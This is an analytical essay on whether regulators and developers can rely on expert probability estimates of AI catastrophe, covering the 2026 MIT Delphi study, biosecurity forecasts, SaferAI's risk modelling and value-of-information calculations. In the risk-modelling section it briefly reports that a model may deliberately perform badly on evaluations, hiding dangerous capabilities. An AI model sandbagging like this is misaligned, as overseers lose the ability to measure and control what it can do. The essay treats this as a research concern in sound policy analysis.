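Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness made it rational to believe in God. Critics say arguments for spending heavily on AI risk share a flaw with his, because if the loss is large enough, any probability above zero justifies almost any precaution. Counting future people might multiply the loss in the example by a million and lower the break-even probability from 4% to 1 in 25 million. The official would then have to take seriously any disaster story she couldn't rule out.

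One reply is that the case for precautions doesn't need such stakes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. They say democratic governments shouldn't be guided by the argument from future generations, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Whether their reply works depends on the precaution. The one that breaks even at a 4% risk passes a cost-benefit test at the panel's median estimate without counting distant generations, but Jones's ten-year programme doesn't pass at a 1% risk unless future people count.

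The objection also applies to arguments for building AI quickly. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, if the benefit of consumption has no ceiling, an AI that could produce infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers to assume a ceiling. Even with a ceiling, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90% when he gives much more weight to the future and assumes that AI halves mortality.

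The probabilities in the AI debate are mostly far larger than Pascal's argument requires. Even the panel's most sceptical member gives 0.1%, and a person who faced a 0.1% chance of dying in an operation would consider the danger real. The objection is much stronger against a precaution that breaks even at one in a million, because experts can't estimate such small probabilities reliably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, a change in the questionnaire moved the public's answers so far that a similar change could reverse the decision on such a precaution.

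## The 2026 MIT Delphi study: should a regulator act on its numbers?

Most of the estimates discussed so far treat AI as a single risk and look ahead to 2100. A regulator more often has to deal with one kind of harm over the next few years. In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published figures that seem better suited to that purpose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, which is an anonymous expert survey run in several rounds. Each expert sees the others' answers and reasons before revising their own. The paper concludes that several AI risks are at a level most systems of risk regulation would not accept, even with sensible precautions.

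### How the panel produced its estimates

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Members needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and posted a form where anyone could nominate themselves. They could track responses only for the first two routes. Of the 826 people invited through those routes, 163 took part. Nine panel members worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government.

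The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. The survey covered 24 categories of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. Members rated only the categories in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each category, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad she expected the harm to be by 2030. She did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points experts gave to the top level, which makes it a linear pool with equal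 weights.

It makes sense not to ask a privacy lawyer about bioweapons, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own field. Comparing the estimates for two categories therefore also partly compares the two groups of experts who gave them.

### What the panel estimated

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. The table gives the five with the highest average severity.

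| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. With pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%, and every category stayed at 5% or more.

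These averages are easy to misread. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) states that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% is the average probability the experts gave, and it doesn't measure how many of them hold any particular view.

Saeri and colleagues calculated the interval with the bootstrap, so it shows how much the average might change with a different draw of similar experts. It doesn't directly show how widely individual answers varied, but we can estimate that from it. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, an interval this wide implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is more than the average, so some answers must have been very high and many quite low. A panel in which three quarters answered 6% and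 one quarter answered 67% would produce nearly the same average and interval, although most of its members would put the risk below 10%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so a regulator can check how closely the real panel resembles this one before saying that "experts" put the risk above 10%.

This Delphi study did not produce consensus on the probability of catastrophe, although the method is known for producing it. Saeri and colleagues applied a strict test for agreement to questions about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them. They didn't apply it to the probabilities, and they report that experts diverged sharply on those. The answers in the later rounds were also less independent because everyone had seen the same summaries, so 120 answers carry less information than 120 separate opinions would.

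### What counted as a catastrophe

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas of harm. Examples include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, global democratic collapse and a global loss of privacy. The 21.5% covers all ten areas, so it is not the probability that dangerous capabilities will kill more than a million people, and it doesn't show how much of the probability the experts assigned to deaths.

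The alternatives are also far from equivalent. At $10 million a death, the American figure that Jones used, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not match across areas, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

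The difference matters when a regulator uses the number. Suppose compulsory testing before release would cost $2 billion over five years and remove a tenth of the risk from dangerous capabilities. If the catastrophe is a loss of $100 billion, the testing breaks even at a probability of 20%. The panel's average of 21.5% is just above that, but the bottom of its interval is below it. If the catastrophe is a million deaths, the testing breaks even at 0.2%, but the panel's average is the wrong figure to compare with that threshold because it includes catastrophes that kill nobody.

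She also can't add the categories' probabilities together, because the categories can overlap and one disaster could lead to another. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, could belong to both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If she treated 18 risks of 10% each as independent, she would get an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If all 18 were the same event, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel for this joint probability, and they warn readers against inferring that it is high.

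The Delphi study also compares its results with other forecasts. Its figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the AI experts' median for 2030 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (0.35%) and about 2,000 times the superforecasters' (0.01%). But in the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people to count. Because the two studies define catastrophe differently, someone could accept the Delphi figure and either tournament figure without contradiction, and neither study can confirm the other.

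Saeri and colleagues say their estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. They cite a question from Metaculus, a forecasting site, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its threshold for deaths is much lower than the study's and its threshold for financial loss is higher, so even close agreement would be weak support for the study's estimates.

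### Is 10% over five years intolerable?

In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the study's press release, co-author Neil Thompson says that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. The paper makes the broader claim that many risk frameworks would do so and would probably require action, and it cites two, both concerning American dams. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeats the broader claim without naming a framework.

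Under such frameworks, the Bureau of Reclamation, for example, assesses a dam by its annual probability of failure and its expected annual loss of life. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses tolerable-risk guidelines as its goal for protecting life. Under the first guideline, according to its *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022), the Corps considers whether society is willing to live with the risk in order to have the dam's benefits. The Delphi study had no questions about benefits.

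Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, has published a numerical limit for accidents that kill many people at once. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. To compare the Delphi figure, one has to convert it to an annual risk. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over five years is

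$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^{1/5} \approx 2.1\%\text{ a year},$$

or about one in 48. That is roughly 100 times HSE's limit. The gap grows if one adjusts for the number of deaths. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the agency has since withdrawn, staff extended the limit to other death tolls by assuming that the acceptable frequency falls in proportion as the death toll rises. Carried all the way to a million deaths, far beyond anything HSE had in mind, the same rule gives a limit of one in 100 million a year, and 2.1% exceeds it by a factor of two million.

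The catastrophes in the Delphi study need not kill anyone, but even if only one in a hundred of them killed 50 people or more, the risk would still be at about HSE's limit.

HSE has a separate limit for the risk to any one person, which for members of the public is a one in 10,000 chance of death a year. If every Delphi catastrophe killed exactly a million people, chosen at random from the world's population, an annual risk of 2.1% would give each person about a one in 400,000 chance of death a year. That is well within what HSE calls tolerable, and the death toll would have to be about 40 million to reach the limit. So whether 10% is intolerable depends partly on whether one judges it by the size of the disaster or by the danger to each person.

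There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. HSE based its limit for large accidents on the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, after Parliament had discussed reports on their risks and ministers had judged the improved sites just tolerable. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam. The limit covers one site or one company's activity, while the Delphi figures cover every AI developer and user in the world. Engineers estimating the frequency of a chemical explosion can also use records of leaks and valve failures, but the Delphi panel had no such records for most of its categories.

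Exceeding the limit for large accidents didn't automatically force anyone to act, either. According to the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were intolerable only because of the total number of deaths. HSE asked companies to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and to make bigger changes when they replaced old plant.

The most useful part of HSE's approach for AI is its rule for risks between intolerable and negligible. A company must keep reducing such a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting any reasonable-looking measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance mentions a suggestion that the cost could be up to ten times the benefit before a company may refuse. The Delphi study defined its pragmatic mitigations as cost-effective, so a regulator who followed this rule would require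 them whether the risk was 10% or 1%. But she would first have to identify the measures, because the study left each expert to imagine them.

### The case against using such probabilities in policy

The comparison with HSE's limits depends on taking the 10% at face value. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not treat such estimates this way. They were writing about human extinction, but much of their argument applies to any AI disaster without a precedent.

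They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. She can count how often similar events have happened, as a car insurer does with similar drivers. This requires a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question, and they think there isn't one for extinction by AI. She can also calculate the probability from a theory that has earned people's trust. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can work out how large an impact would cause a global disaster. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

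That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which a sceptic might accept from someone with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success at predicting elections says little about AI, and that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never gives less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. With a floor of $\epsilon$, the average difference between their logarithmic scores is of the order of $\epsilon^2$, while chance alone gives the scores a variance of about 0.1. Telling the two apart with confidence takes about $1/\epsilon^4$ forecasts, or 100 million for a floor of 1%.

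They think pooling doesn't solve the problem because the forecasters may share a bias. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' average answers.

Their remaining argument is that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download leaves people who would have used them worse off, and it owes those people an explanation. Citing the experts' average of 21.5% doesn't provide one unless the experts can say where the number came from.

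### How well the case holds up

The thought experiment is weaker than it looks because it compares the two forecasters' scores over all their forecasts. A sceptic could instead look only at the events to which the cautious forecaster gave 1%. On average, half as many of these would happen as she predicted, and about 2,000 such forecasts would usually be enough to notice, because around 10 of the events would happen instead of 20. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives 1% to 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, but the chance of that would be only about 5% if the forecasts were right. A regulator could therefore find out whether experts inflate small probabilities in general. She still couldn't be sure that the finding applied to AI catastrophe, so the argument depends mostly on the objection about reference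 classes.

That objection doesn't apply equally to all 24 Delphi categories. Saeri and colleagues note that some, such as cybercrime, have precedents that help anchor an estimate, while misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation do not. Experts disagreed more about the categories without precedents. A regulator could reasonably give more weight to the panel's view of a $100 billion cyberattack than to its view of authoritarian lock-in. However, the published average for weapons and cyberattacks combines several kinds of harm.

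Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. An expert who isn't sure of the right probability does best to report the average of the values she considers possible, and a few high values can pull this well above the middle one. This is true, but a regulator needs the average to calculate an expected loss.

A common reply to sceptics is that a regulator who refuses to use these numbers still has to estimate the risk. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has also made a forecast, but people will interpret the word differently and nobody can score it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

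Their point about legitimacy is stronger, but it applies to permitting an activity as well as restricting it. Allowing a dangerous activity imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, and they can also ask for reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. British law on major industrial hazards puts it on the operator, who must show in a safety report that it has taken all necessary measures. A legislature has to choose between these arrangements, because neither follows from the probabilities. Its choice may affect the outcome more than any pooled estimate, because when the evidence is this thin, whoever has to prove the case will often fail.

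Another comment under the essay raises a problem that better forecasts wouldn't solve. A policymaker needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which requires a baseline. For asteroids, the baseline is what would happen if nobody did anything. AI has no natural "do nothing" baseline, because companies are always working on making it do what people want, since a system that doesn't is a bad product. The Delphi study's two scenarios are an attempt to supply one. The results suggest that experts expect reasonable measures to cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by nearly half. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those measures brief, and concede that experts may have imagined different policies. They didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

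### Policies that help across the range

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The first reader adds that these policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

The testing requirement from earlier, for example, costs $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year. Suppose it also makes AI systems harder to use for ordinary crime, and that such crime causes $10 billion of damage a year. If the testing prevented 4% of that damage, it would pay for itself even if no catastrophe would ever have happened, and the regulator could defend it to people who think the Delphi panel's estimates are absurd. Any reduction in the risk of catastrophe would be a further benefit.

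The advice is good where such policies exist, but it is too strict as a general rule. Some precautions are useful only against disasters. A vaccine stockpile is wasted if the disease never spreads, so nobody who followed this advice would buy one. The regulator would also have to reject any measure that would be too expensive to justify if the risk were negligible, however likely she thought the catastrophe. For those decisions, she has to consider how large the risk is.

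### What existing rules require

TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes most AI rules as voluntary or based on general principles, with limited enforcement. In two of the more specific sets of rules, lawmakers have avoided depending on a probability of catastrophe.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. They commit to writing a safety framework, testing for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, deciding in advance what level of risk they will accept, and reporting serious incidents. They must estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, but may express the result in words, as a score or as a probability. A company could cite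 a pooled estimate in this analysis. The code doesn't include a probability above which a company must stop.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The duties depend on how much computing power a company used for training and, for the heaviest ones, on its revenue. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It gives no percentage for "material". Its damage threshold is a hundredth of the Delphi study's, so a regulator would need a different survey to learn how likely such incidents are.

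Both sets of rules rely on things an official can check, such as the size of a training run, a published document or an incident. This makes them easier to enforce than a rule triggered by a pooled estimate, which a company could challenge by convening its own panel. The American government has also responded more readily to a demonstrated ability than to expert forecasts. According to TechTarget, the Trump administration arranged voluntary early access to advanced models after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed.

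### Evidence to weigh or a number to adopt

A regulator has a poor case for deferring to the Delphi panel's 21.5%. The figure is the average of widely scattered answers from people who chose to take part and whose accuracy on such questions nobody has tested. The event they were asked about might also mean either a million deaths or a large financial loss.

The regulator can still learn something from the panel's estimates. Most people who study these risks for a living evidently put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 well above one in a million. If a measure against a $100 billion loss breaks even at a 2% chance of that loss, she has to argue only that the panel's average isn't more than ten times too high. She can cite the panel alongside other evidence, such as past losses from cyberattacks and the results of safety tests. If the measure breaks even at 20%, the decision depends almost entirely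 on whether the average is right to within a point or two, and she has no way to defend a claim that precise.

The regulator has to assume less to use the panel's ranking of risks than to use its percentages. If she has money to investigate only a few risks, she could reasonably begin with dangerous capabilities and weapons, which came near the top in both the severity ratings and a separate question about members' three greatest concerns. She shouldn't rely on the exact order, because the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The order also depended on the question, with overreliance on AI coming eighth among the members' concerns but twentieth by severity.

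The panel's expertise gives a regulator no special reason to follow it on some questions, such as who should be responsible for reducing AI risks. Its members assigned most of that responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, but Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data won't settle. Many of the paper's 188 authors also served on the panel, so the paper's call for regulation comes partly from the people whose answers it reports.

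Whatever she decides, she should publish the number and explain why she trusts it as much as she does. Some experts thought estimates of nuclear risk were too uncertain and too difficult for people to grasp, but HSE published its account anyway because it believed the public should have accurate information about industrial risks and how they are controlled. The seismic committee held its technical integrator to a similar standard.

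If the regulator needs a probability for a particular rule, she would do better to commission one. She could ask a panel to estimate the chance of a million deaths and the chance of a $100 billion loss separately, each with and without the proposed rule. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how well specific precautions work, a part of the calculation that their own study left out.

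## Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics: estimates tied to a test result and a safeguard

A year before the Delphi study, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which experts estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic. They estimated it again assuming that AI had reached a stated capability, and a third time assuming that specific safeguards were also in place.

### The panel and its estimates

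The panel had 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters. An article carried by Wish Pittsburgh dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025. The event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

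| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are a package in which AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and stop users from tricking those models into answering dangerous requests, and the law requires suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to the capability questions.

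### The test result came years early

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the institute and the non-profit SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%.

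This error affects the baseline much more than the conditional estimate. Writing $E$ for the epidemic and $T$ for AI matching the virologists by early 2026, the date the survey specified, the baseline should satisfy

$$P(E) = P(T)\,P(E \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(E \mid \text{not } T).$$

If $P(E \mid T)$ is 1.5%, a baseline of 0.3% requires $P(T)$ to be at most 20%. If the risk without the capability is 0.2%, $P(T)$ must be about 8%, though group medians need not obey the formula exactly. The 0.3% baseline therefore depended on the capability being unlikely to arrive so soon. Once it had arrived, an official who trusted the panel should have raised her estimate to 1.5%. If the institute had published only the baseline, she would have known that it was too low but not by how much.

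Later evidence casts some doubt on the 1.5%. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One group had internet access only, and the other also had language models. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, or four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the trial's report, estimates that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped a little, but far less than the virology test had suggested.

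The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 27% success rate for the group with language models. That would have meant about 21 successes, but there were four. The virologists' median forecast was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%.

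The same people estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined this time as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

The virology result was already public when this second panel first answered, so one might have expected a figure closer to 1.5%. The panels had different members, which may explain the gap. People asked to imagine a test result may also overestimate how much it will change their forecasts, because they picture a model that is impressive in every other way too. Either way, an official can't assume that experts will still stand by a conditional estimate once the condition comes true.

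The second panel's estimates rose with the assumed success rate of novices. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the panel's median estimate for the outbreak would be 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the first panel's 1.25% for a similar assumption. I would therefore put more weight on a trigger based on people's performance in a laboratory than on one based on a model's answers to questions. The drawback is that a trial takes months, and developers have since replaced the models tested in this one.

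### What a developer can do with a conditional estimate

A conditional estimate gives a developer something to watch for, while a bare estimate that the risk of an epidemic is 0.3% gives no indication of when to act. The US National Academies have recommended a similar "if–then" strategy for AI and biology, which *From capability uplift to capability governance* describes as a way to avoid speculative prediction. An observable development leads to an assessment, which leads to a safeguard. The developer can decide how to respond before there is commercial pressure to explain away an awkward result.

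The estimates can also be used to calculate what the safeguards are worth. If each death is valued at $10 million, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion. Cutting the annual probability from 1.25% to 0.4% is then worth $8.5 billion a year, and more if the epidemic kills more than 100,000 people. But a developer can adopt only its own part of the package, because screening by suppliers needs a law. The 0.4% estimate doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from each part.

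The drop may also overstate the safeguards' effect. An expert might reason that governments that mandate screening take epidemics seriously in other ways, in which case her 0.4% would partly reflect those other policies. To avoid this, the survey has to ask what would happen if someone introduced the safeguards and nothing else changed. Similarly, a forecast tied to a test result doesn't imply that the result itself causes the risk, since a developer doesn't make its model any safer by declining to run the test.

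Researchers can check some parts of the forecast, although they will not be able to check the 1.5% estimate against a record of epidemics. The first panel was wrong about when AI would match the virologists, and the second panel was wrong about the trial. Researchers can also survey the same experts after a trigger occurs to see whether they revise their estimates as they said they would. Repeating the trial would test another of the second panel's predictions, a median success rate with language models of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

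### When a test is worth paying for

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has the dangerous capability. To keep the example simple, no other advanced model exists. The annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3% if the model lacks the capability. If the model has it, the risk is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. Safeguards cost $3 billion a year, and an epidemic costs $1 trillion. The expected annual costs, in billions of dollars, are:

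| | Capability present | Capability absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 12.5 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Safeguards | 7 | 6 | 6.2 |

With no further information, the developer should go without safeguards, because the 20% probability of the capability is below the break-even probability of 3/8.5, or about 35%.

A perfect test would let the developer install safeguards only when they are needed. The average cost would be 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.8, which is $1.1 billion less than 4.9. This saving is the value of information. In general, for actions $a$, test results $t$ and loss $L$,

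$$\text{VOI} = \min_a E[L(a)] - \sum_t P(t)\,\min_a E[L(a) \mid t].$$

The first term is the expected loss from the best action without the test. The second is the average expected loss if one waits for the result and then chooses the best action.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the capability is present. A positive result raises the probability of the capability from 20% to 69%, so the developer installs safeguards. A negative result lowers it to 2.7%, so the developer doesn't. The average cost is now $4.15 billion, and the test is worth $750 million. If the test costs $100 million, a thirtieth of the price of the safeguards, the developer should run it.

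The value comes only from cases where the result changes the decision. In the next table, only the cost of the safeguards changes.

| Annual cost of safeguards | After a negative result | After a positive result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | Install | Install | 0 |
| $3 billion | Don't install | Install | $0.75 billion |
| $6 billion | Don't install | Don't install | 0 |

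When safeguards are cheap, even a 2.7% chance of the capability justifies them, so the developer should install them without paying for the test. When they cost $6 billion, even a 69% chance doesn't justify them. The test is also worthless if the developer is already fairly sure whether the capability is present. If safeguards cost $3 billion, a developer whose initial estimate is below about 5.7% or above about 83% would make the same decision after either result.

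Before a developer runs a test, a regulator can therefore ask what the developer will do after each possible result. If the developer would release the model whatever the result, the test has no value for that decision, though outsiders may still learn something from it.

### Building an estimate from steps

The epidemic panels gave their probabilities directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way to build conditional estimates from smaller judgments. The team works at the research organisation SaferAI and has applied the method mainly to cyberattacks.

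An analyst begins by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so she keeps a small set that past incidents and plausibility suggest are the most important. For each scenario, she then estimates

$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{harm per success}.$$

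An attempt has several steps, and $P(\text{success})$ is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The analyst first estimates everything for attackers who don't use AI, relying on historical rates where she can.

Next, she links the steps to benchmarks. She ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asks experts how likely an attacker would be to complete the step using a model that could do tasks up to a given level but usually failed at harder ones. The answers for about five levels give a curve, which she can use to convert any new model's score into a probability. The experts follow a modified Delphi process and give a range as well as a best guess. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models in place of human experts.

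Suppose 20 attackers each make five attempts a year, and each success does $5 million of damage. An attempt has three steps, with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, so it has a 10% chance of succeeding overall, and the expected damage is $50 million a year. If a new model's benchmark score raises the estimate for the middle step to 80%, the overall chance rises to 20% and the expected damage to $100 million a year. A safeguard that brought that step back to 40% would prevent $50 million in expected damage a year.

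The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from the experts' ranges. Each run takes all its inputs from one expert, chosen with equal probability, so the average result is a linear pool of the experts' final answers. Bates's simulation of AI risk instead mixed different respondents' answers in the same run, which can produce a combination of answers that no respondent believes.

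Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a similar model for epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. If AI passed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, his estimate of the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. The 90% range around Righetti's 1.0% is 0.15% to 13%. If the simulated probabilities followed a lognormal distribution with that range and a median of 1.0%, their mean would be about 2.5%, which is the figure to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

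### What the steps leave out

The total leaves out any scenario the analyst didn't think of, and any unmodelled route through a scenario she did include. Murray and colleagues set the allowance for such routes to zero for simplicity. They also acknowledge that their selection of scenarios favours familiar kinds of attack, although they expect new kinds to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Even if every included number is right, the result is only a lower bound on the total risk. A developer can use it to show that a risk is too high, but not that the overall risk is acceptable.

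Errors shared across steps are harder to see. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. If the errors are independent, the average chance of success is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If a common cause makes all four probabilities 30% or all four 70%, the average is 12.4%. In each run, the simulation draws each step separately unless the analyst has added the common cause to the model.

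Murray and colleagues note that evaluators may fail to bring out a model's full ability, through lack of effort or because the model deliberately performs badly. Every probability that depends on a benchmark score would then be too low, in all scenarios at once. They expect that if their models included this possibility, it would influence the results more than any other input. Their current models also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

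The method is meant to show which further tests are worth running. Murray and colleagues suggest identifying the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty or on which the experts disagree most. That is a sensible way to draw up a list, but reducing uncertainty isn't valuable in itself. If the risk is above the developer's limit at every value in an input's range, measuring that input more precisely won't change the decision.

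Checking the results is difficult because there is little data on harm caused by AI. In one small test, Murray and colleagues gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This shows that he was paying attention, but not that the other nine were right. Murray and colleagues also hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with particular tasks. This would be valuable because such predictions can be far off, as in the laboratory trial, where forecasters expected a success rate about five times the one Active Site found. If a model multiplies its steps together, a fivefold overestimate of one step raises the final estimate fivefold.

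## AI companies in September 2026: should a developer defer?

An AI developer decides whether to train and release the systems that these experts worry about. In September 2026, several people who build such systems publicly estimated how likely AI was to kill everyone, and their employers had to respond.

According to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, the turning point came on 8 September, when researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI act as people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% in a video covered in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving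 systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said 10–20% in August. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, adds that Hinton called any such number a wild guess.

These figures don't all describe the same event, so their similarity doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Hubinger meant extinction within ten years, while Nanda's reported figure has no deadline. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which had little more than four years left. Hubinger's claim is stronger than the 10% median in the latest AI Impacts survey, because the survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment.

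Pooling such statements would also be a mistake because the result depends largely on whom the compiler includes. Scribner also lists about 20% for Elon Musk, 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. With each range replaced by its midpoint and "above 10%" treated as 10%, the linear and logarithmic pools of everyone except Yampolskiy are both about 14%. Adding him raises the linear pool to 29% and the logarithmic pool to 51%.

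Amodei's range is no lower than Hubinger's figure, although it covers a broader set of outcomes. They may disagree more about what to do than about the risk.

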